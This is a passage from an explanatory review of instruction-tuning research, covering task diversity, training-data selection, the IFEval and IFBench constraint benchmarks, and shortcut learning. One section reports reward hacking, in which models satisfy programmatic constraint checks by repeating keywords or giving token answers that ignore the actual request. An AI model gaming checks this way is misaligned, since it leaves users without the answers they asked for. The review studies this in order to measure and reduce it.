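| Trained | Question answering | 86.8 | 87.2 | 86.4 |

Adding the other 1,500 tasks to training made no apparent difference on the tasks already in the training set, but it often improved performance greatly on unfamiliar tasks. This improvement had almost stopped by the end, with the average over all categories rising only from 44.5 with 1,024 tasks to 44.7 with 1,531.

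Some of this improvement probably came from interpreting the instruction better, without any change in underlying ability. The model trained on 16 tasks scored 17.1 on cause and effect with the instruction alone and 50.3 when the prompt also included five worked examples, so it could evidently do much of the task once the examples showed what kind of answer to give. With worked examples, the model trained on all 1,531 tasks scored 59.6, so its lead shrank from 45 points to 9. In partly held-out question answering, however, the larger training set still added 34 points when both models received worked examples.

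Training on more tasks didn't improve reasoning, but adding a small amount of data whose answers include written-out reasoning did. When this data made up 1% of the training mixture, the zero-shot score on two withheld reasoning tasks rose from 2.4 to 31.3. That gain overstates the improvement in reasoning, because the score measures overlap with a reference answer that contains an explanation, so a model gains a lot just by writing one. With five worked examples to show the expected form, the same data raised the score only from 22.0 to 32.0.

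It is harder to say whether the number of tasks or the number of categories matters more. When *OPT-IML* trained on only the four largest categories, the score for cause and effect was already 60.3, almost as high as with all 93 categories. As it added the other categories, the score for detecting toxic language rose from 36.4 to 61.6, while the score for word analogies fell from 32.5 to 13.5. But the four largest categories contain 673 tasks, so this comparison started with a lot of variety. Wang and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately. Performance kept rising with more tasks, but not with more than 64 examples per task.

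### Trading examples for instructions

Real tasks differ in so many ways that the effect of variety is hard to isolate. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, therefore used an artificial task in which they could control the number of instructions exactly. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. For example, the rule "aa → bac" turns "caaba" into "cbacba". If the string occurs more than once, the model should replace only the leftmost occurrence.

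The researchers trained small language models from scratch, so pretraining could not help. They kept the training set at one million examples and varied the number of rules, using S examples of each of I rules so that I × S = 1,000,000. They tested each model on 100,000 examples with rules that were not in its training set.

| Different rules | Examples per rule | Result on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
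| 100 | 10,000 | Fails |
| 400 | 2,500 | Accuracy rises sharply around here |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Generalises |
| 100,000 | 10 | Generalises |

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules all failed, even with thousands of examples of each rule, while those trained on at least 1,000 all succeeded. A plausible reason is that a model can learn a short list of rules one by one, but a long list favours learning how replacement works in general.

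In a variant of the task, some rules didn't apply to the given string, and the model then had to return the string unchanged. Models trained on too few rules always returned it unchanged. If half the test cases were of this kind, such a model would score 50% without being able to follow any new rule.

In the main experiment, the same random process generated the training rules and the "unseen rules" used for testing, so the results show less about out-of-distribution performance than that term suggests. Zhang and colleagues changed the distribution in a further experiment. They trained models on rules with a restricted structure, such as strings in which every letter appears three or more times in a row, and tested them on rules with looser restrictions. Models trained on one type of structure handled new rules of the same type but got nothing right on the looser ones, however many rules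 they had seen. Training on both repeated letters and repeated patterns (such as "abcabc") didn't help. After the researchers added a third type, mirrored patterns, the models generalised to looser rules if they had trained on more than 500 rules.

Real training collections are also uneven, with many examples of a few tasks and few examples of the rest. Among models trained on 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply when a few rules made up most of the examples, because there were very few examples of the others. Models trained on 10,000 or more rules lost little accuracy.

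The threshold of about 400 rules is specific to this task and this kind of model. When the target string could occur up to 20 times in the input, models trained on 500 rules got between 0% and 7% right if the string occurred the same number of times in every training example. Training on a mixture of five different numbers of occurrences raised this to 62%, so varied inputs partly made up for a shortage of rules. With only 200 rules, the mixture made no difference.

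Zhang, Wang and Charton (2025), in *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*, found a similar benefit in a pretrained model, with far fewer rules. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral to apply algebraic identities, such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), inside long expressions. As the number of identities used in training rose from 10 to 40, with the number of examples fixed at 50,000, accuracy on unseen identities rose from 44% to 80% for simpler expressions and from 33% to 58% for more complicated ones.

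### Does fine-tuning teach skills or bring them out?

These experiments suggest that a model needs training on many instructions before it can follow new ones. The Llama 2 model tuned only on poetry could also write recipes, which seems to contradict this. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a pretrained model already connects instructions with suitable responses, and that fine-tuning only has to make those responses likely enough for the model to produce them.

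Their most direct evidence comes from fine-tuning Llama 2 on about 1,000 good responses, each preceded by an empty prompt, so the model could not learn from training which response belongs to which request. This model won 43.3% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned copy, nearly twice the share that the poetry-tuned version won. The researchers also tested whether a model gives a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a good response to a different instruction. The base model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 77.4%, so fine-tuning did not improve this ability.

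They even produced a working assistant without fine-tuning, by combining the base model's word probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the response, discourage repetition, and adjust the probabilities of 15 words or symbols by fixed amounts. This version won 24.4% of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, about the same share as the best model trained on a single task. One test request was to explain kickball, a skill that the three rules could not plausibly have supplied.

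But these results mostly concern requests that pretraining covers well, and the win rates suggest that ordinary instruction fine-tuning still adds a lot. Llama 2 trained only on maths problems won just 23.7% of its comparisons. The version trained only on chess games did no better than the base model, and answered almost everything with chess moves. The narrow models also had some help, because the researchers chose the number of passes through the training data by testing on a separate set of general requests. They tuned the three rules on that set too. A company that trains a model on poems and chooses its settings by the quality of the poems might see less general ability.

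The speed of the gains also supports the idea that fine-tuning brings out skills the model already has. He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization during Instruction Tuning*, tested Llama 2 on unseen tasks at short intervals during fine-tuning. On the *Super-NaturalInstructions* data, scores rose from about 15 to over 35 in the first ten steps, which used only about 160 examples. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model a large range of skills.

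He and colleagues also found that the choice of early examples matters. When they grouped the training data by task, the model's error on certain unseen tasks dropped suddenly partway through training, as if it had just been trained on relevant examples. They then compared the training and test examples using numerical representations of their meaning. Training on the most similar examples first improved performance on unseen tasks more than leaving them until later. They concluded that this kind of generalisation depends on similarity between individual examples, regardless of their task labels, and is not truly "zero-shot".

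A training example similar to the new task could teach the model part of a skill, or it could show the model which existing skill to use and how to format the answer. Either could improve performance on the new task, so the gain alone doesn't show which happened. A rough test is to put worked examples in the prompt. If a barely tuned model then does nearly as well as a heavily tuned one, as happened with cause and effect in *OPT-IML*, it already had most of the ability.

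Where pretraining has not supplied an ability, training on varied instructions seems to teach it. The string-rewriting models were trained from scratch, so they had no pretrained ability to draw on. Llama 2 could already replace strings, so Zhang and colleagues gave it a harder task. It had to replace one word in a sentence with another, then encrypt the new word by shifting each letter a given number of places through the alphabet. After training on too few instructions, it succeeded only on sentences that needed no replacement, which it copied. After training on more, it could do the whole task with words outside its training vocabulary. The two accounts are therefore compatible. For the retailer, a few hundred varied examples may be enough to make a pretrained model answer ordinary letters and recipe requests, but an unusual procedure for calculating refunds would have to be taught.

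### Mixing different kinds of data

Developers usually have a fixed budget, so they have to choose which training examples to include. Zhang and colleagues tested this choice in a 2025 paper, using practical tasks as well as algebra. A coding model fine-tuned on 20,000 coding examples averaged 64.2% on a set of coding tests. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general instructions raised the average to 67.1%, higher than the 66.4% from 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 gave an average of only 64.5%, so almost all of the benefit disappeared when general instructions replaced too many coding examples.

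Most of the improvement in the average came from one test, HumanEval, where the score rose from 62.2% to 68.3%, or ten more problems solved out of 164. The score on the other main test, MBPP, fell slightly.

The effect was much larger for general assistants. The same team fine-tuned Mistral on different mixtures and used IFEval to measure how well it followed output constraints. It scored 25.3 after training on 20,000 examples of maths, coding and logic, and 24.7 after training on 80,000 examples from the same collection, so the extra data didn't help. When half of the 20,000 examples came from OpenOrca, a broader collection of instructions, the score rose to 43.9.

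The researchers attribute this to diversity, but similarity could explain it equally well, because OpenOrca's general instructions resemble IFEval's prompts more closely than maths problems do. Separating the two would require another mixture that is as varied as OpenOrca but no closer to IFEval than the maths problems are. Under either explanation, if the public will ask about many things that staff never do, a few thousand general instructions are likely to be more useful to the retailer than a few thousand more staff requests.

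### Selecting a small part of the data

Many researchers have tried to save training time by keeping only the best examples. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (April 2026), Han and Huang compared five ways of choosing 10% of a dataset. Their own method tries each example as a demonstration in the prompt and measures how much it helps the model with related instructions. It keeps the most helpful examples but skips any that are too similar to one already chosen.

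Models trained on the small subsets did better on most tests of knowledge than models trained on the full data. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.0% on a set of difficult science questions when trained on all of the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, and 59.0% when trained on the tenth that Han and Huang's method selected. When a language model judged the two models' responses, the model trained on the subset won more often than it lost, by a margin of about 21% of the prompts.

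IFEval gave the opposite result. For both models and both training datasets, training on the full data led to a higher score than training on any of the five subsets. Llama 3.1 scored 48.8 when trained on all of Alpaca-GPT4 and 42.4 when trained on the best subset. So the judge had preferred a model that was worse at doing exactly what the user asked. Han and Huang conclude that following instructions depends more on covering enough different cases in training, while scores on knowledge tests benefit more from removing poor examples.

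That fits the earlier findings on variety, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. Every model went through its training data three times, so those with the full data also received about ten times as much training. Repeating the subset to match that amount would show how much of the difference the extra training explains. Selection also didn't always help outside IFEval. In a medical experiment that kept 30% of the data, Llama 3.1 scored 65.3% on one set of medical questions, compared with 71.3% after training on everything.

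In *Follow the Features* (November 2026), Swift and Psounis reduced the data even further. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features, to pick 100 examples from the Alpaca dataset. Qwen 3 8B scored 1.59 points higher with those examples than with the whole dataset on a measure that combines a judge's preferences with benchmark results. The advantage came entirely from the judge's preferences, because the full dataset gave better benchmark results. This is a reason to check compliance with instructions separately from overall appeal when choosing training data for unfamiliar requests.

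Selecting training examples helps even less when the starting model already follows instructions well, as most models a retailer could download today do. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) includes notes from an AI agent that spent 15 rounds choosing up to 5,000 examples from a pool of 50,000 to improve the IFEval score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model began at 47.3%, and no selection raised its score. The best attempt, which used eight examples and a single training step, only matched the starting score. The agent attributed the losses to training settings that were too aggressive for a model of this size and made it lose some of its existing abilities.

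## Why do models follow familiar output constraints better than new ones?

Developers train their models on the familiar constraints, which explains part of the difference. The new constraints that researchers use for comparison are also harder, so comparing scores alone can't separate the two causes. Further training helps models follow new constraints, but much of that improvement has come with worse answers.

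### IFEval and IFBench

IFEval adds constraints to ordinary requests and uses a program to check whether responses meet them. It has 25 types of constraint, or templates. *SEIF* (2026) quotes a typical example, which is to write more than 400 words. By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on IFEval.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned little beyond those 25 templates. They built IFBench from 58 new constraints, some suggested by language model users and others written to test skills such as counting and copying. One constraint is to "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences". The benchmark has 300 prompts, most of which combine a constraint with a request from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

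The team also wrote IFTrain, a set of 29 further constraints for training, and describes it as separate from IFBench. But the published lists contain one near-identical pair, which both require a given keyword as a particular word of a particular sentence. Some others are similar. For example, IFTrain requires one palindrome and IFBench requires ten. Most of IFBench's 58 constraints have no such counterpart, so it is still a test of new constraints, but some differ from the training constraints much more than others.

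### What training on constraints achieved

The main experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. It had already been trained with SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses and no separate reward model. The researchers then applied RLVR, using requests from Tülu 3's SFT data with added constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, programs checked the constraints, and training favoured the responses that scored above the average for their prompt. The researchers gave two other instruction-tuned models the same kind of training.

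| Starting model | IFEval, before → after | IFBench, before → after | Gain on IFEval | Gain on IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 | 12.8 | 27.9 |

All three models gained at least as many points on the new constraints as on the familiar ones. Tülu 3's gain on the new constraints (IFBench) was 172% of its gain on the familiar ones (IFEval), but its IFEval score could rise by at most 18.9 points. The comparison also depends on the scale used. Training removed 59% of Tülu 3's failures on IFEval and only 26% on IFBench, while its odds of success rose by similar factors, 2.8 on IFEval and 2.4 on IFBench.

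The improvement on IFBench was uneven. Tülu 3's score on constraints about individual words, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, rose from 7.0 to 48.1. Its score on counting constraints rose only from 45.3 to 53.1.

Meanwhile, the model's score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores for school maths and general knowledge fell by only 1.1 and 2.3 points, so it had kept most of its knowledge and maths ability but gave less appealing answers.

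### Which training choices helped

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training data in several ways, mostly with the same Tülu 3 model.

- **Constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints in a prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.
- **Familiar constraints.** The team trained on all of IFTrain plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the IFEval constraints. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on the number.
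- **Values.** Many templates contain a number, as in "at most N sentences". When the training values didn't overlap with the test values (20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test, for example), IFEval scores were consistently lower. A wider range that included the test values did as well as the test range itself, and often better.
- **Whole categories.** Leaving out all constraints on length or on keywords hurt the IFEval score most. Leaving out those on capitalisation or format made almost no difference.

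The last result may be weak evidence about transfer between categories. Before training, the model scored 68.6 on length and 79.3 on keywords, but 82.9 on capitalisation and 94.2 on format, so the two categories whose omission mattered, length and keywords, also had the most room to improve. Comparing scores on the omitted category alone before and after training would show whether training on the other categories helped.

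A high IFEval score also didn't guarantee a high IFBench score. In a comparison of training methods, the team applied RLVR to the same Tülu 3 model using about 32,000 prompts. The model scored 89.7 on IFEval, close to the main experiment's 92.2, but only 30.6 on IFBench, 14 points below the main experiment. The reason isn't clear, but it may be that the training set included only prompts for which at least one of five other models had met every constraint, which excluded the hardest ones.

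### Overfitting or difficulty?

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two benchmarks that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints. The gap alone can't establish this, because the other benchmark's constraints may also be harder. A model that had never trained on either set would probably still do better at writing 400 words than at writing a story whose 26 sentences begin with the letters of the alphabet in order.

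The Tülu 3 experiment described earlier provides better evidence of overfitting, since the model seemed to learn little beyond the 25 templates from synthetic data with IFEval-style prompts. The later RLVR, with more kinds of constraint, clearly did transfer, so constraint training can lead to overfitting with some data but does not always do so.

Another of the team's tests suggests that difficulty matters a lot. The model is given a finished answer and must rewrite it to meet a constraint. After RLVR on ordinary prompts, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.7 on IFBench in this form and 45.9 in the usual form, although the constraints were no more familiar. However, a model trained from the Qwen base model scored slightly lower in the rewriting form than in the usual one (50.0 against 55.8).

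Separating novelty from difficulty requires a crossed experiment. Researchers would divide the constraints into sets A and B, train one copy of a model on each, and test both copies on both sets. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 90 | 45 |
| Trained on B | 80 | 55 |

The copy of the model trained on constraint set A scores 45 points lower on set B, which is new to it, than on set A. But on each set, the copy trained on that set scores only 10 points higher than the other copy. Novelty therefore accounts for 10 points of the drop, and the other 35 arise because B is harder.

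In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), Li, Sun and colleagues changed one constraint in an instruction and trained the model on pairs of responses, in which one response fit the original instruction and the other fit the changed version. They trained with DPO on 12,000 examples in each of two runs, one using IFEval prompts and the other using the training prompts released with IFBench.

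| Model | Training prompts | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 71.2 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 90.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFBench training set | 82.2 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 80.6 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 88.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFBench training set | 88.7 | 34.4 |

Qwen scored 8.5 points higher on IFEval and 2.9 points higher on IFBench with the matching training set. Llama did no better with it on either benchmark. All four trained models still scored between 47 and 59 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval, which suggests that difficulty accounts for most of the gap.

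The experiment probably understates the effect of novelty, because the IFBench training set doesn't generally use the 58 test constraints, so most of the constraints on IFBench were new to both copies. Completing the comparison would require training a model on half of the 58, with fresh requests, and testing it on both halves. The IFEval test also had only 108 prompts, so 8.5 points is about nine prompts.

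### Scores in late 2026

When IFBench appeared in 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues reported that leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) still found IFBench scores below 50% for some models from that period, with 41.3% for GPT-4.1, 43.3% for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 and 47.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The best models have since scored far higher. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Grok 4.3 first on its *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed with 82.9% each. These scores are about as high as Tülu 3's on IFEval before the extra training.

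The 58 constraints that were difficult for models in 2025 are evidently less difficult for newer ones. But the constraints and the IFTrain data have been public since then, so any developer can train on similar material. A score of 83% in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that a model can follow unfamiliar constraints than the same score would have been on the day of release.

### Obeying the constraint and doing the task

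IFBench's programs check whether a response meets the constraint but not whether it answers the request. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a model that exploited this during training. When given a maths problem about a flower shop and required to include certain keywords, it repeated the keywords over and over.

Models in commercial use have a milder form of the problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), three strong models rated how well IFBench responses answered the underlying request. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 out of 10 without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00.

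Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since nobody can write a good recipe without repeating a word. A few IFBench constraints tell the model not to answer the request, so following them leads to a low rating. Those cases can't explain all of the loss, because Yoon and colleagues found the steepest decline from RLVR on constraints about individual words, none of which forbids an answer. Tülu 3's largest gain had come on the same type of constraint.

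A short formula shows what the reward leaves out. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

p(y|x, c) ∝ p(c|x, y) · p(y|x)

The first factor on the right is high when the response meets the constraint, and the second is high when the response plausibly answers the request. The checking program rewards the response only for meeting the constraint.

To bring back the second factor, Yoon and colleagues had the starting model answer each training prompt with and without its constraints. They then calculated each answer's per-token probability given the request alone, and used the two values as the ends of a range. During training, a response that met at least one constraint received a bonus if its own probability fell within the range, and no reward if it was above. The upper limit was needed because rewarding probability without one had produced long, repetitive text. The table gives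 averages over five model settings.

| | IFBench score | Quality of the answer (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Reward for constraints only | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| Reward with the probability range | 34.6 | 4.59 |

Protecting answer quality reduced the gain on new constraints from 18.0 points to 7.7. Using a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model instead worked less well. In a test on the smallest model, the IFBench gain was less than one point when the penalty was strong enough to preserve quality.

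Pyatkin and colleagues had tried another remedy on Tülu 3. When a response met a constraint, they raised its reward if a reward model also scored it highly and lowered it if not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only about 30, compared with 44.6 under the original reward. Yoon and colleagues' method took the same Tülu 3 model to 29.8. Better methods may score higher, but these results suggest that much of the original 19-point gain depended on the model neglecting the request. A retailer's assistant fine-tuned on constraints alone might explain a late delivery in exactly 25 words without saying when the parcel will arrive.

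### Constraints on sections and content

Newer benchmarks try to test both the format of a response and how well it does the task. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to write a document from an outline, with separate constraints for each section. For example, one section of an article on ice hockey must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the championships began. Programs check the first two requirements and a language model judges the third. A response that gets the format right but has no substance scores close to zero.

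On these outlined tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 and the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 0.95. When constraints applied to the whole document, their scores were 0.71 and 0.84. The two kinds of task contain different numbers of constraints, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of scope alone. But the ranking of models also changed, with GPT-5.5 falling from first of the nine main models to fifth.

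The team then trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on either IFTrain or LIFT-Train, which was built the same way as the benchmark. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, in the last two rows, are instruction-following benchmarks with broader requirements that neither training set imitates.

| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
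| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Training on IFTrain again damaged the answers, and the median response to a set of held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5. Training on LIFT-Train avoided this, but hardly any of its benefit transferred. The model gained 39.9 points on LIFT-Bench and no more than 1.1 on any other benchmark, which is at most 3% of the LIFT-Bench gain and could be due to chance.

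Transfer was much better when only the scope changed. For Qwen3 32B, training on outlined tasks alone raised the score on whole-document tasks from 60.4 to 80.5, about two-thirds of the gain from training on both kinds. Training on whole-document tasks alone produced a little under half of the possible gain on outlined tasks. The constraint types and the source of topics stayed the same in these tests, so the model had less to adapt to than it did on IFBench.

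Collections that mix many kinds of constraint have transferred more widely. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 16,000 prompts from several sources, including IFTrain and the MulDimIF collection. Programs and a language model checked whether responses met the constraints. When a response missed some, the method removed those constraints from the instruction and reused the pair as a success. The model gained 28.0 points on MulDimIF's benchmark, 9.6 on IFBench and between 3.6 and 6.7 on four broader benchmarks. The language model that supplied rewards in training also judged some of the tests, so part of the improvement may reflect biases in its scoring.

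Wen and colleagues built some of their training prompts from that collection. They generated new constraints by combining a scope (such as the last sentence of every paragraph), something to measure and a permitted range. They also gave partial credit for near misses. Qwen3 8B improved from 33.7 to 57.0 on IFBench. Most of the gain came from the new data, since training on it without partial credit already gave 55.0. The model's maths and science scores hardly changed, but the team didn't report whether its IFBench responses still answered the requests.

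## What can a model learn instead of following the instruction?

A model can learn any rule that gives the same answers as the instruction on all the training data. Suppose the retailer's software adds the line "Give all prices in pounds" to every staff request. The assistant may have learned to use whichever currency the prompt names, or it may have learned to write pounds regardless of that line. Both rules give the right answer to every staff request, including the ones the retailer set aside for testing. They differ only when the retailer opens a shop in Dublin and changes the line to "Give all prices in euros".

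*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave very differently in use, though developers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

A bigger test set from the same source may not help. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) points out that held-out data from the training source can't distinguish between rules that are all nearly optimal on that source. If two rules disagree on a fraction δ of staff requests, a random test set of n requests contains no disagreement with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. If they disagree only on requests for euros, and one request in 1,000 asks for euros, that probability is about 61% for a test set of 500. If no member of staff asks for euros, δ is zero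 and no number of staff requests can distinguish the two rules.

Underspecification doesn't always make scores much more variable on shifted data than on familiar data. In *WILDS*, the average standard deviations were 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data, excluding two datasets whose official scores cover small groups. This is probably because each dataset's training data comes from several sources, such as different cameras, and a shortcut that works for one source often fails for another.

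### Renamed commands in a puzzle game

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that used a shortcut of this kind in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The researchers used SFT to train Qwen2.5 7B on 3,981 positions from small puzzles, each paired with the correct next move and no reasoning. Every training prompt called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right".

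They then tested the model on equally difficult puzzles with renamed moves. One set used the numbers 1 to 4, another the letters A to D, and a third used an arbitrary mixture in which "*" meant up and "M" meant right. The prompt always explained the new names.

| Test | Success after training with fixed names | Success after training with varied names |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar commands | 0.98 | 0.91 |
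| Letters | 0 | 0.92 |
| Numbers | 0 | 0.89 |
| Mixed symbols | 0 | 0.84 |
| "Fake" environment | 0.93 | 0 |

The three zeros in the middle column have several possible explanations. The unfamiliar prompt might have left the model unable to find good moves. The model might have found good moves but mixed up their new names. Or it might have kept choosing good moves but used their old names, which the game no longer accepted.

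Lin and colleagues first counted how many of the model's answers used permitted names. Most did early in training, but the share then fell rapidly. The model had stopped using the new names, but this count doesn't measure whether its moves were still good.

The fake environment shows whether the model is confused or is ignoring the instruction. Its prompt explains the new names, but the game accepts only the old ones. A confused model would fail, and so would a model that followed the prompt, because the game rejects "1" as a move. Only a model that plays well and ignores the new names can score highly. The Qwen model scored 0.93, almost as high as on the ordinary game, so it had kept nearly all of its skill and was ignoring the instruction.

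Lin and colleagues' explanation, the frozen-prompt hypothesis, is that a model learns to ignore any part of the prompt that never changes during training, because it can predict every answer without that part. Llama 3.1 8B behaved the same way, scoring 0.92 on the familiar commands, 0 on all three renamed sets and 0.90 in the fake environment.

The hypothesis worked less well in a second task, a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 5 or 7 in the tests. Llama fell from 0.71 to 0 and scored 0.68 in the fake version, as expected. Qwen fell from 0.61 to about 0.24 but scored only 0.01 in the fake version, so something other than playing by the old values must account for most of its loss.

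### What varied prompts teach, and what they leave out

For the right-hand column of the table, the researchers drew four random words for each training example and used them as the names of the moves. A model that identifies the right move and the four allowed words, but ignores which word means which move, can give the correct word a probability of only 1/4. This adds log 4, or about 1.39, to its training loss on every move. Ignoring the explanation adds nothing to the loss when the names are fixed, so varying them creates an incentive to use the instruction.

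The fake environment confirms the change. The retrained model scored 0 there because it used the names in the prompt, which that game rejects.

These results are probably slightly inflated, because for each training method Lin and colleagues reported the saved version of the model with the best average score across their tests, including the renamed puzzles. The varied prompts may also allow a subtler shortcut. The paper's example of such a prompt lists the names in the order up, down, left, right, and its descriptions of the test sets follow the same order. If the order never changes, a model can learn to copy the first name in the list whenever the move is up, without using the direction the list assigns to it. Shuffling the list at test time would reveal this.

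Varied names didn't help with harder puzzles. The researchers tested larger grids, two boxes instead of one, and both together, using the familiar commands.

| Training data for Qwen | Larger grid | Two boxes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names, answers only | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Varied names, answers only | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Varied names, with written reasoning | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

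The difficulty here is planning further ahead, and reading the names of the moves more carefully does not make a model better at that. Adding written reasoning to the training answers did help, because it showed the intermediate steps. That reasoning came from a larger model that had already been trained on the game with reinforcement learning, so these examples contained a lot of extra information.

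The card game shows the same limit. After training with varied card values, Qwen scored about 0.70 when face cards counted as 5 or 7, but only 0.09 when they counted as 12. It had learned to look up the value of a king, but it had never trained on sums with numbers above 10.

Lin and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the model's weights. In Sokoban, a mild penalty nearly eliminated Qwen's success in the fake environment and left its score on familiar commands at 0.99. But its scores on the three renamed sets were uneven, at 0.12, 0.17 and 0.67. In the card game, the same penalty cut Qwen's score on familiar cards from 0.61 to 0.24. Varying the prompt worked better, and the retailer could do this easily by having its software put different currencies in the training prompts and convert the prices in the answers to match.

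### Rewards can favour a shortcut too

Reinforcement learning doesn't remove underspecification, because different rules can earn the same reward in training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial case in which a small Gemma model was given two personas. "Alice" answered quiz questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical. At first the model used each persona about half the time.

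The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. Training had made the model select Alice every time, and Alice refuses questions labelled B, so the fall did not mean that the model had lost any answers.

A simplified model of this process treats the assistant as a mixture of fixed behaviours:

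π(y|x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y|x), summed over i

Here πᵢ is a behaviour and wᵢ is the probability of using it. If training changes only these probabilities, every behaviour whose average reward is below the maximum eventually disappears. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, among behaviours tied for the highest reward, those that start with higher probabilities become more likely relative to the others. So if following the instruction and using a shortcut tie for the highest reward, training favours whichever the model was more likely to use at the start.

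The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training, where the data isn't deliberately built to include a persona that refuses half the questions.

### Learning the form of the answer

The model in the puzzle game ignored one line of the prompt. Kung and Peng tested whether models need the task description at all. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the *Super-NaturalInstructions* tasks with shortened task definitions. For classification tasks they kept only the list of permitted labels, and for tasks that require free text they removed the definition completely. Models trained and tested with these shortened definitions did almost as well on new tasks as models with the full ones.

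In a second experiment, they kept the definitions but replaced the worked example in each training prompt with one that had the right format but a wrong answer. The change made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task. With 200, the model trained on correct examples did slightly better.

Much of the benefit of fine-tuning in these experiments came from learning which labels were permitted. Before training, only 27% of the model's answers to classification tasks were permitted labels. After training on a single example per task, 97% were, and accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% expected from guessing at random among the permitted labels. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than which labels were permitted.

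This also helps explain why T0 had improved so little on the same benchmark. Only 65% of its answers to classification tasks were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those labels, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%, which suggests that its original score had understated its ability.

The experiments don't show that models ignore instructions altogether. The prompts with stripped-down definitions still contained two worked examples, from which a model could infer the task, and the prompts with misleading examples still contained the full definition. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, which was trained more broadly. Without further training, its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when they removed the definitions, so Alpaca was clearly using them.

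A model learns the answer format first because nearly every training example shows it. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, answering "True" or "False". After 300 steps, 90% of its answers to unrelated trivia questions were also "True" or "False", even though the prompt included a worked example of a trivia answer.

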